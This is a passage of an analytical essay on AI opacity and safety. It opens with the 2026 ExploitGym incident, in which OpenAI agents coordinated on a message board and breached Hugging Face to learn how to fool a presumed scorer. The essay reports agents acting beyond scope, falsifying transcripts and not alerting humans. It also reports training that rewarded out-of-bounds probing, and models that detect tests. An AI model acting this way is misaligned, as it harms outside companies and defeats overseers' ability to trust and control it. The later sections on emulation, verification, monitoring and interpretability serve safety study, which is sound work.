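The best-supported finding is that the trouble began with impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. These findings are based on counts, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agents' motives. But they don't explain why an agent with an impossible task would attack a company instead of giving up.

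Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer. The early explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

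Wijk and colleagues classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or computing resources | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 percent by solutions or records. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The difference may be small, because an agent could use a record of someone else's attempt for either purpose.

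I would not rely heavily on these percentages. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most very long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail and could not rule out that the model had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

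It is clearer that many agents knew they were doing something they weren't supposed to. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The investigators found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

These agents don't much resemble the models in the insecure-code experiments, which behaved like comic villains. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first obeyed. A different result from Wang and colleagues looks closer to this behavior. Models they trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the study's main test of misalignment,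 but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in these models.

All of this evidence about the agents' motives comes from what they did and wrote. Models can give false accounts of their own reasoning, as the experiment on adding numbers showed. These agents tried to disguise their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is some evidence that their written reasoning was candid.

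### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched the internal model's training records for the origin of the behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test only from outside. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools couldn't do this, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Reinforcement learning makes whatever precedes a reward more likely, and OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run.

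OpenAI thinks the message board had a similar origin. The company had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool. In rare cases they began to cooperate through improvised channels, and training then reinforced this. As in the insecure-code experiments, the models learned something broader than their trainers intended.

This account is plausible, but a rising curve is weaker evidence than Betley's control conditions. A stronger test would train the same model without the faulty rewards and see whether it still broke out. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the account. The independent investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, and the investigators could not run the internal model.

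OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that giving the agents the instructions and software it uses for customers reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The same weights can evidently behave very differently across settings.

### Missed warnings and the shutdown

OpenAI had seen signs of the problem for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service in the same way, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, closed the holes they knew about, and allowed tests to resume on July 7. OpenAI says its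 incident-response leaders had not recognized the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The pause came after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. On July 20 it stopped ExploitGym. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work with the internal model's family, though it found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and moved the weights into restricted storage.

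OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

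### Would understanding have prevented them?

Researchers with a functional understanding of the model would probably not have been surprised by the insecure-code experiment. Someone who knew that the model stored bad advice together with villainous characters could have predicted the result. Even a partial understanding might have been enough to predict it. When Wang and colleagues compared features using only the fine-tuning data, without any test of misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were among the 100 that had strengthened most.

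However, a developer could also have found the problem without any theory, by asking the model a few dozen questions about subjects other than coding. Someone would still have had to think of asking a coding model about philosophy, just as the payroll technician had to think of trying the right date.

The break-in involved several failures, and most had little to do with opacity.

| Failure | Would functional understanding of the model have helped? | Does understood software have this problem? |
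|---|---|---|
| The test included tasks that no model could solve | No | Yes |
| The package service had security holes | No | Yes |
| Staff let a run continue after an alarm | Perhaps, by making the danger plainer | Yes |
| Training rewarded agents for going out of bounds | Yes, though better checks on the rewards would too | Not in this form |
| Nobody foresaw that hundreds of agents would attack an outside company | Yes | Rarely |

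The break-in probably would not have happened if the isolation had held, or if OpenAI had stopped the tests in June. Neither required insight into the model's weights. Understanding the model also might not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI might not have acted on what it learned. By July 5 it had direct evidence that something had seized control of an internal service during its tests, and it let the tests resume two days later.

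Opacity did make the repair harder. Engineers who find a fault in a program they understand can remove the instructions responsible. OpenAI could close the route its agents had used in June, but it had no comparable way to find and remove their tendency to look for routes, and the agents found another on July 8.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts investigating the worst cases to be able to run the models and analyze their training data, so they could check OpenAI's account of what the agents had learned in training.

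## Building emulations first for the sake of safety

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building human brain emulations before any other human-level AI, because people have a great deal of experience of each other. Nobody had comparable experience of agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. An accurate copy of a woman would have her memories, habits and motives. Anyone who had worked with her for twenty years could predict much of what the copy would do from familiarity with her behavior, without understanding how her neurons produced it.

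An accurate copy is safe only if the original person is trustworthy and the copy stays trustworthy after its owners speed it up, duplicate it and put it to work in a world unlike the one she knew. Researchers also have to produce the copy before somebody uses the same discoveries to build something worse.

### How the proposal developed

Anna Salamon reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants in a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to human-level AI. In a 2011 talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". She didn't expect development to stop there, since emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than we can. Emulation was meant to give careful people more time to work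 on safety. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, its researchers would have four thousand years of thinking time before anyone caught up.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Better computers, brain scans and models of neurons would also help people build brain-like AI.

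Later that year, after a conference called the Singularity Summit, researchers spent two days on the question. They estimated only about a 14 percent chance of a good outcome if some other kind of AI came before emulation. Even so, their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, mainly because doing so would probably bring superhuman AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. They admitted that their way of collecting opinions had many shortcomings.

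Interest revived when AI began to advance quickly. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) cites this progress as the reason for revisiting the subject, which the institute thought nobody had evaluated comprehensively since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Another document from the institute, *foresight neurotech workshop 2023*, sets three conditions for the strategy: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems.

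At the workshop, David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who goes by "davidad", presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue from November 2023. Its organizer explained that uploading was attractive because one could run safety researchers faster instead of trying to make them more productive.

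The dialogue includes a rough estimate of the cost of imaging. A human brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimeters. Swelling the tissue elevenfold in every direction, so that its proteins are visible under a microscope, increases this to 1.9 cubic meters. Imaging all of it within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes as fast as existing ones, which would cost $120 billion in total. Scanning with X-rays might cost only $3 billion, but it can't distinguish many kinds of protein.

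In the comments, Dalrymple said he was no longer pursuing uploading. He didn't think it would save the world, and he expected uploads made by any process he knew of to be unable to learn or form new memories. One commenter thought this would make them nearly useless, because a copy of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't build on new ideas would know far more string theory than GPT-4 but couldn't write groundbreaking papers as Witten does. The organizer wondered whether a mathematics champion copied on the way into an exam could solve the problems without lasting new memories. Dalrymple thought such copies could be enough if researchers can break hard problems into short tasks for workers who remember nothing of each other's work, but he was very unsure that they can.

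The condition about timing now looks hard to meet. Even Schons's hopeful estimate puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and AI companies already use language models to speed up their own research. For emulation to come first, governments would probably have to hold back other AI for decades. Salamon mentioned that people might instead use a partly controlled AI to develop emulation, but they would then have to trust that AI before they had any emulations to help them.

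### Will a copy stay familiar?

A copy that works for one calendar year at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years. Nobody has observed a human mind for much more than a century. The copy would also meet thousands of duplicates of itself and might have no body. Friends of the original person would have little basis for predicting how the copy would behave after eight centuries in these conditions.

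*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) described a way around the problem. Owners could save a copy's state, subject duplicates of it to psychological tests and staged situations, and use only a state that had passed. They would delete each working copy after a limited time and start again from the saved state, so the copy's values would have no time to drift. Language models can sometimes recognize a test, and so can a suspicious person. But a restored copy wouldn't remember any earlier tests, and the testers could learn from each attempt.

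This remedy conflicts with the reason for wanting fast researchers. Copies that restart every week stay familiar, but they can't spend centuries on a hard problem. They would have to pass on their results in notes, so Dalrymple's doubt about dividing the work would apply again. Copies that run for centuries could do the research, but their owners would know much less about who was doing it.

Even if a copy's motives never change, it may be no wiser than the original. If ordinary researchers would accidentally build a dangerous AI, emulated researchers might make the same mistake. A commenter on the dialogue guessed that safety researchers with a hundred years to work would choose a plausible-sounding solution that didn't work, and that everyone would then die. Another asked why more time wouldn't help them find out that it didn't work. Salamon answered that emulation changes the researchers'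 circumstances. They would be under less pressure from rivals, and their thinking would speed up along with computers, so the machines available for dangerous experiments would not keep getting faster relative to their thinking.

A project would also have to decide whom to copy. The first scans will probably destroy the brain, and one commenter thought that anyone who volunteered would be very unusual and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others pointed to astronauts and mountaineers, who also accept a high risk of death, and to people who are already dying. So a project could find volunteers, but it might not find any among the few people it would trust with so much power.

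### Editing a mind nobody understands

Sooner or later somebody would want an emulation to be smarter than the original brain. Engineers who don't understand the brain could still make random changes to the emulation, test the results and keep the version that did best. Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

A simple model shows why. Suppose a team makes a thousand random variants of a copy, keeps the one that scores highest on a test of ability, and uses it as the parent of the next thousand. The best of a thousand will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). If the edits' effects on ability and on kindness have a correlation *ρ*, then the average change in kindness, also in standard deviations, is

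change per round = 3.2 · *ρ*

If *ρ* is zero, kindness wanders at random. Random changes partly cancel, so after 100 rounds it will typically be about 10 standard deviations above or below where it began. If *ρ* is −0.1, kindness also falls steadily, by about 32 standard deviations over the same period, in addition to the random changes. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the effects of edits add up. But in a trial of a hundred variants, chance would usually hide a correlation this weak. A team with a thousand variants could detect it, provided it could measure kindness as reliably as ability.

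Supporters of emulation reply that the team could go slowly. It could give each improved generation time to work out a safer way of making the next, or stop after a small gain and let the slightly cleverer copies research other kinds of AI. Selection might be slow anyway, since the only good test of a mind's ability may be to watch it attempt difficult work. Other emulations running at the same speed could monitor the process.

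A cautious team needs its rivals to be cautious too, so the same reasoning favors strict regulation, or even a monopoly, over Hanson's world of many competing firms. Wide sharing would make the loss of familiar motives more likely in this case.

### Copies that die for the group

Shulman argued that competition could change the population of emulations even if nobody edited their brains. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could save one member at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterward. He thought this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also test a teaching method or a simulated drug on a million copies and keep only the most successful. Emulations that wanted to go on living would refuse to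 take part.

In a free market, copying emulations would push wages down until they barely covered hardware rent. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid everyone else for computers, and emulations who cared about their own survival could no longer afford to run. A government could forbid this, but if economies doubled every few weeks, any country that allowed it might soon be far stronger than those that didn't.

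Shulman also imagined a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, which would give them a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, such losses would be no worse than the routine deletions of a normal working day, and it could replace its members as soon as it had the hardware.

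The individual members might still be thoroughly human, and people today already die for countries and causes. But the human institutions we know are made up of people who differ from one another. Suppose a government orders a hundred police officers to do something terrible, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If the officers are fresh copies of one person in the same situation, they will probably all refuse or all obey, and the chance of any refusal stays close to 5 percent. Even someone who knew that person very well could be wrong to expect the force to behave like an ordinary one.

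Shulman saw advantages in this uniformity as well. Rival countries could check a treaty with joint teams of copies loyal to each side, then reset the inspectors to a saved version so that they took no secrets home. The same methods could protect a liberal constitution or keep a dictatorship in power forever. He recommended choosing and testing the earliest emulations very carefully, because their values might decide which of these happened.

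### What half an emulation could be used for

Before researchers have a complete brain emulation, they will have good models of some brain regions, or models that behave like a person for thirty seconds and then gradually go wrong. A recent argument against emulation research is that these partial results make it harmful. A finished emulation would be very helpful, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would mainly give AI companies new components. Those companies are better at finding uses for such components than the neuroscientists who discovered them, and they don't have to wait until someone has modeled the parts of the brain that make people humane.

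Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation would make this worse. If a team modeled a human brain the way Lappalainen's team modeled the fly's visual system, it could reward the model for being useful much more easily than for resembling a particular person. Each gap filled this way would make the system more capable without making it more like that person. In 2017, Daniel Eth compared the safety of emulation with that of AI built from scratch and AI loosely based on the brain. He noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers AI loosely based on the brain the least safe of the three. Engineers can't read the design of a partly copied brain, and nobody knows its character.

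A large secret project might keep its partial results to itself, though its staff could leave with what they know, and rivals would learn a lot just from hearing that it had worked. Opponents of emulation research accept that AI companies have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but answer that neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer them much. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the possibility that the danger of helping AI companies may hardly matter if human-level AI is coming soon anyway. Language models have weakened the case against emulation research in this respect, but they have also made emulation less likely to arrive in time.

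Steven Byrnes shares the fear of spillover but still thinks researchers should map the brain's connections. In his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, and anyone who understood these algorithms could quickly build superhuman AI. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the social instincts that he thinks underlie friendship and morality. He wants neuroscientists to work out the drives first and the learning algorithms much later, but nearly all researchers with a talent for algorithms study learning.

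He argues that connection maps suit this order. A map of the cortex mostly records what one person has learned, as a weights file does for a neural network, and reveals little about the learning rule. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits, which a map would help a lot to identify. If complete human maps already existed when someone worked out the learning algorithms, emulation might also follow soon enough to be useful. If a team reproduced the cortex correctly but got the drives wrong, the copy would be as clever as the original person but lack the drives that made her safe.

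In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Adam Marblestone and Payne build on a similar idea to propose that the United States government spend $150 million over five years mapping the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose these animals because their social lives differ. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing the brains might show which circuits make a mammal sociable, and AI developers could use those circuits as a model when designing rewards.

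It is uncertain how much the maps would reveal. Signals that bypass the wiring caused errors in predictions from the worm's connectome, and they may matter a great deal in the circuits for hunger and attachment. Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. The proposal is not careful about spillover either. Its final year includes a workshop to plan "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs", and it lists training in brain-inspired AI engineering as a benefit. Byrnes's case depends on researchers stopping short of the learning algorithms, and this program would give some of them a reason to continue to them.

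### Do language models inherit human motives?

Companies have already built language models, which learned from people but are not copies of any particular person. If these models picked up human motives along with human language, they might offer some of the safety that supporters of emulation hoped for.

There is a reasonable argument that networks trained on human writing learned to represent human motives. People write to persuade, comfort, boast or get even, and a network that represents those motives will predict their next words better than one that doesn't. The dialogue on Dalrymple's plan cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many instances of a thing is to be that thing. The insecure-code experiments also fit this view. Most people would hesitate to trust a man who quietly sells faulty work, even for advice on other subjects. The models'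 bad behavior spread beyond code in much the same way, which was easier to predict from knowledge of human character than from the training examples.

But the toxic persona feature also shows the limits of this inheritance. A model that can imitate both villains and nurses doesn't necessarily share the motives of either, any more than a novelist shares the motives of all her characters. An emulation would have the motives of one particular person, which that person's friends could describe.

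A network can also match what people write without copying the mechanism that made them write it. Many different mechanisms could produce the same words in every situation the training text covers but different words in a new one. Thiergart raised this worry even about a network trained to imitate brain activity, which might have human-looking inputs and outputs but behave unpredictably outside its training data. Another participant thought brain activity was slightly better to imitate than words, because it carries more information about how the mind works, but saw the same danger. Researchers who copy the mechanism itself can run it to see what it will do in a new situation, while those who only match its outputs are relying on the network to have generalized as a person would.

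Further training may then weaken whatever a model got from human text. Reinforcement learning rewards results, whether or not a human would have reached them the same way. OpenAI's agents sounded familiar when they wrote about their peers, but training had apparently strengthened their habit of acting outside the limits set for them. Nobody could have judged by how much from experience with human writers.

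One participant in the dialogue distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave much like people but work differently. Researchers could tell which kind an emulation was by checking whether its responses had the same causes as those in the living brain, but they couldn't do this for a language model because it has no original to compare it with.

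## AI systems designed to be understood

If an AI is not copied from a person, nobody can judge it by knowing the original, but its builders might still make it safe by designing it so that they know what each part is for. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that no leading AI company works this way. They wrote that today's AI is "grown, not crafted", so its engineers have no design to consult when it misbehaves.

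Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy, as Yudkowsky had in 2008, but they think it could one day become a science, as alchemy gave way to chemistry. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that much the same genes built the brains of people who chipped handaxes and people who invented nuclear reactors. This suggests that intelligence has general principles to discover, which might not be true if people had needed a new brain region for every task. A mother can also predict her son's behavior better than the best formal model of the brain can, so his behavior must have some structure that nobody has written down yet.

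They add that researchers have already explained some pieces of thinking, such as what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another. Under a rule called minimum message length, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total:

total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the data, given the hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Recording each toss as a one or a zero takes 1,000 digits. Someone who first states that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time can use a shorter code for the common result and record the same tosses in about 470 digits. The explanation "a witch did it" doesn't shorten the record, even though it sounds simple, because it fits every possible sequence equally well.

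These arguments make it likely that there is more to learn about intelligence, though they don't show that anyone will learn it soon. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ChatGPT could stay hard to understand even after decades of study. Their example of an AI that people fully understand is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Programmers wrote it by hand and can explain each part. They couldn't predict its moves without playing chess as well as it did, but they knew it would never move a bishop like a knight or do anything except play chess. Nobody has built a system with anything like a language model's range that people understand this well.

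### Proving that a system stays within limits

In 2024, six months after discussing a plan for uploading brains, Dalrymple proposed an unrelated route to safety with Skalse and other colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful AI to supply a mathematical guarantee that it is safe, because tests can find faults but can't show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bridges are a more hopeful precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

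The guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification in that world model, ideally by producing a proof.

Imagine a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller, with a neural network choosing the dose every hour. Write *x* for the milligrams of the drug in the patient's blood, *u* for the dose, and *c* for the fraction that the body clears in an hour. The world model is

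*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *c*) · *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), with *c* at least 0.15

The specification is that *x* must never exceed 10. Engineers add a limiter that cuts any larger dose down to 1.5 milligrams. If the patient has at most 10 milligrams in the blood now, then in an hour the amount will be at most

0.85 · 10 + 1.5 = 10

So a patient who starts with none of the drug never goes above the limit. The proof holds for any network, including one that nobody understands or one that selects doses to kill the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the main AI can remain uninterpretable. People have to understand the world model and the specification instead, each of which is one line long in this example.

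The proof also assumes a good deal. A patient with failing kidneys might clear only 5 percent of the drug an hour, and the amount could then climb toward 30 milligrams. The valve might stick, or 10 milligrams might be too much for someone who has been drinking. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for mistakes of this kind by including uncertainty in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* in any hour, the guarantee holds for *n* hours with a probability of at least

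(1 − *ε*)^*n*

When *ε* is one in 10,000, that comes to 98 percent for a week but only 42 percent for a year.

Human behavior is harder to model than kidney function. One suggestion in the paper is to list everything a person might do and make the proof cover all of it, which avoids having to predict what the person will do. But if the list includes a nurse injecting a second large dose, no limit on the pump can keep the patient safe, and the verifier will reject every design.

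Critics may say that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably would also need an accurate model, so such models must be possible. But an attacker only needs to foresee the results of one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The attacker's model might also be one that no person can read.

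Proving even fairly simple properties of ordinary software also takes specialists a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science could do most of it. People wouldn't have to trust those systems or follow their reasoning, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof. The nearest-term uses they describe are modest, such as translating code from one language to another or building DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. As of late 2026, no company is known to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose language model.

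### Copying the steps of human reasoning

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes building software that reasons in human-like steps which people can inspect. Despite the name, it doesn't involve scanning brains. The goal is "predictably boundable systems", which are systems whose limits their builders can state beforehand. Conjecture thinks building such systems is much simpler than giving a very capable AI the right aims, and would be a useful step toward doing so.

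For example, an insurance company could have an agent with access to its email and bank account handle a whole claim. Or it could use one small model to find the date and amount on the form, another to find the clause that applies, a few lines of ordinary code to compare the dates, and a clerk to approve the payment. The clerk can read everything that passes from one step to the next. The first model can output only a date and an amount, so it can't write to a customer, however strange its workings are.

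In this example the safety comes mostly from the narrow outputs, so it shrinks as the outputs get richer. A component that writes legal arguments or computer programs can put almost anything into them. Mistakes also accumulate. If five independent steps each succeed 99 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 95 percent of the time. An older problem is that people can't describe many of their own reasoning steps. Nobody can write down how they recognize a cat, which is one reason programmers turned to training.

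It is hard to judge how Conjecture meant to deal with this, because it withheld most of the technical details, citing the race among other developers to build powerful AI. One reader of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* complained that a small organization is most useful when others can add its results to their own work, and that this plan would matter only if Conjecture succeeded enormously. Another reader thought the proposal was worth having because it was so different from the rest.

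The plan has since become more practical. Longterm Wiki lists a Conjecture roadmap from December 2024 that uses the term "Cognitive Software". In August 2026 Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* page described training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly, and combining them to automate real work, with harder problems still presented as a later stage. This approach resembles careful business automation. It may well be safer than a general agent, but it is still unclear whether anyone can reach a general agent's abilities this way.

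### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI's researchers have tried to train networks that people can understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A neuron that could have had 2,000 inputs would then have two on average, so the network has much less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

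To find out whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, another program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task. It froze every other neuron at its average activity, so they carried no information about the example. A circuit passed if its loss was 0.15 or less, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

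One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which mark comes next.

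The circuit for closing lists is a better test of whether this is functional understanding. In Python, a list opens with a square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two brackets to close it. Gao and colleagues found that the model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks across the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Anyone who knows this can predict an error on long lists. Two opening brackets in ten items of text give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. If the nested list grows to twenty items with no more opening brackets, its average also falls to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a simple list.

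It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also fool the model by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. They had found both faults by studying how the model worked, which the payroll technician could not do with her program.

However, the team chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to explain. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the team thought it would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. The computing used in training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year, so that difference equals three to five years of growth. Such a delay might be tolerable if it really made AI safer, but nobody has shown that the ratio would stay the same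 in larger models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020. They don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model.

Some researchers suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with a set of translations between the two models' internal states. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. They hope to use this method one day to study a narrow but important subject such as deception.

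*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) applied the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Its main sparse model was still of the kind Gao's team had trained on code, so by then the method had produced finer explanations of small models but no interpretable large model.

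### Why understanding may not be enough

An engineer can prove that a system meets its specification and still be wrong about what the specification should require. The pump that never exceeds 10 milligrams would also pass if it gave no painkiller. If the engineers add a rule that patients must report little pain, a pump that sedates patients until they can't report anything would pass too. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A more capable planner would be better at finding such gaps, so it would need a more accurate specification.

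People also make mistakes in systems they understand. The programmers who wrote the payroll software knew what every line did, but they still stored years as two digits. A proof can rule out many such mistakes, but only if its assumptions hold. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In some memory chips, a program can change data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly reading the neighboring row. Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the proofs down to the processors and sensors, which would add assumptions that people could get wrong. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026 partly through security holes in ordinary software, the kind engineers can read.

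Another worry is that the insight needed for safety would also speed up AI. An engineer who could see exactly how a network plans could presumably find and remove the wasted steps. Yudkowsky made this point about emulated brains in 2008, and it helps to explain Conjecture's secrecy. The danger is smaller with existing methods. Sparse training, for example, makes a model a hundred times more expensive, which doesn't help a company in a race. A real theory of intelligence would be more dangerous, and might do as much harm as good unless governments could enforce a halt to the race to build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether intelligence is intelligible matters mainly for what people should do after they have stopped that race. During such a halt, researchers could study intelligence without handing each discovery to a competitor.

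### The comparison with medicine

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used this history to defend opaque medical AI. He argued that regulators should ask for careful evidence that a medical AI is accurate and reliable, and shouldn't insist on an explanation.

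A convincing explanation can mislead in medicine too. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a controlled trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

Trials work well for drugs partly because the people running them can survive a failure and learn from it. A bad drug may kill some volunteers, but the harm stops when the doctors withdraw it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, doubts the same would be true of AI. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he thinks a major loss of control would do much more harm than a nuclear meltdown.

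Being in a trial doesn't change how a pill acts, but it can change how patients feel, because they know about the trial and have expectations. Researchers therefore hide from them who is getting the real drug. The equivalent for a language model is to disguise the test as ordinary use, but models sometimes detect the test anyway and may then behave well only because it is scored.

In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer raises the possibility that even a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone may have faults too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 10,000 have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. In a service with ten million conversations a day, it would happen about a hundred times a day. Drugs also have rare side effects, and regulators rely on doctors to report them after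 approval.

OpenAI has defended a similar approach. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored some access. Those failures were useful because staff could stop the model and study what went wrong. By contrast, the break-in at Hugging Face had already harmed another company by the time OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

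None of this counts much against London's own examples. A program that reads X-rays cannot act outside the clinic, and there is no reason to expect it to behave differently in a trial, so accuracy on many patients is good evidence that it works. The comparison fails for agents that can recognize a test and do lasting damage outside it.

### Safety cases for training runs

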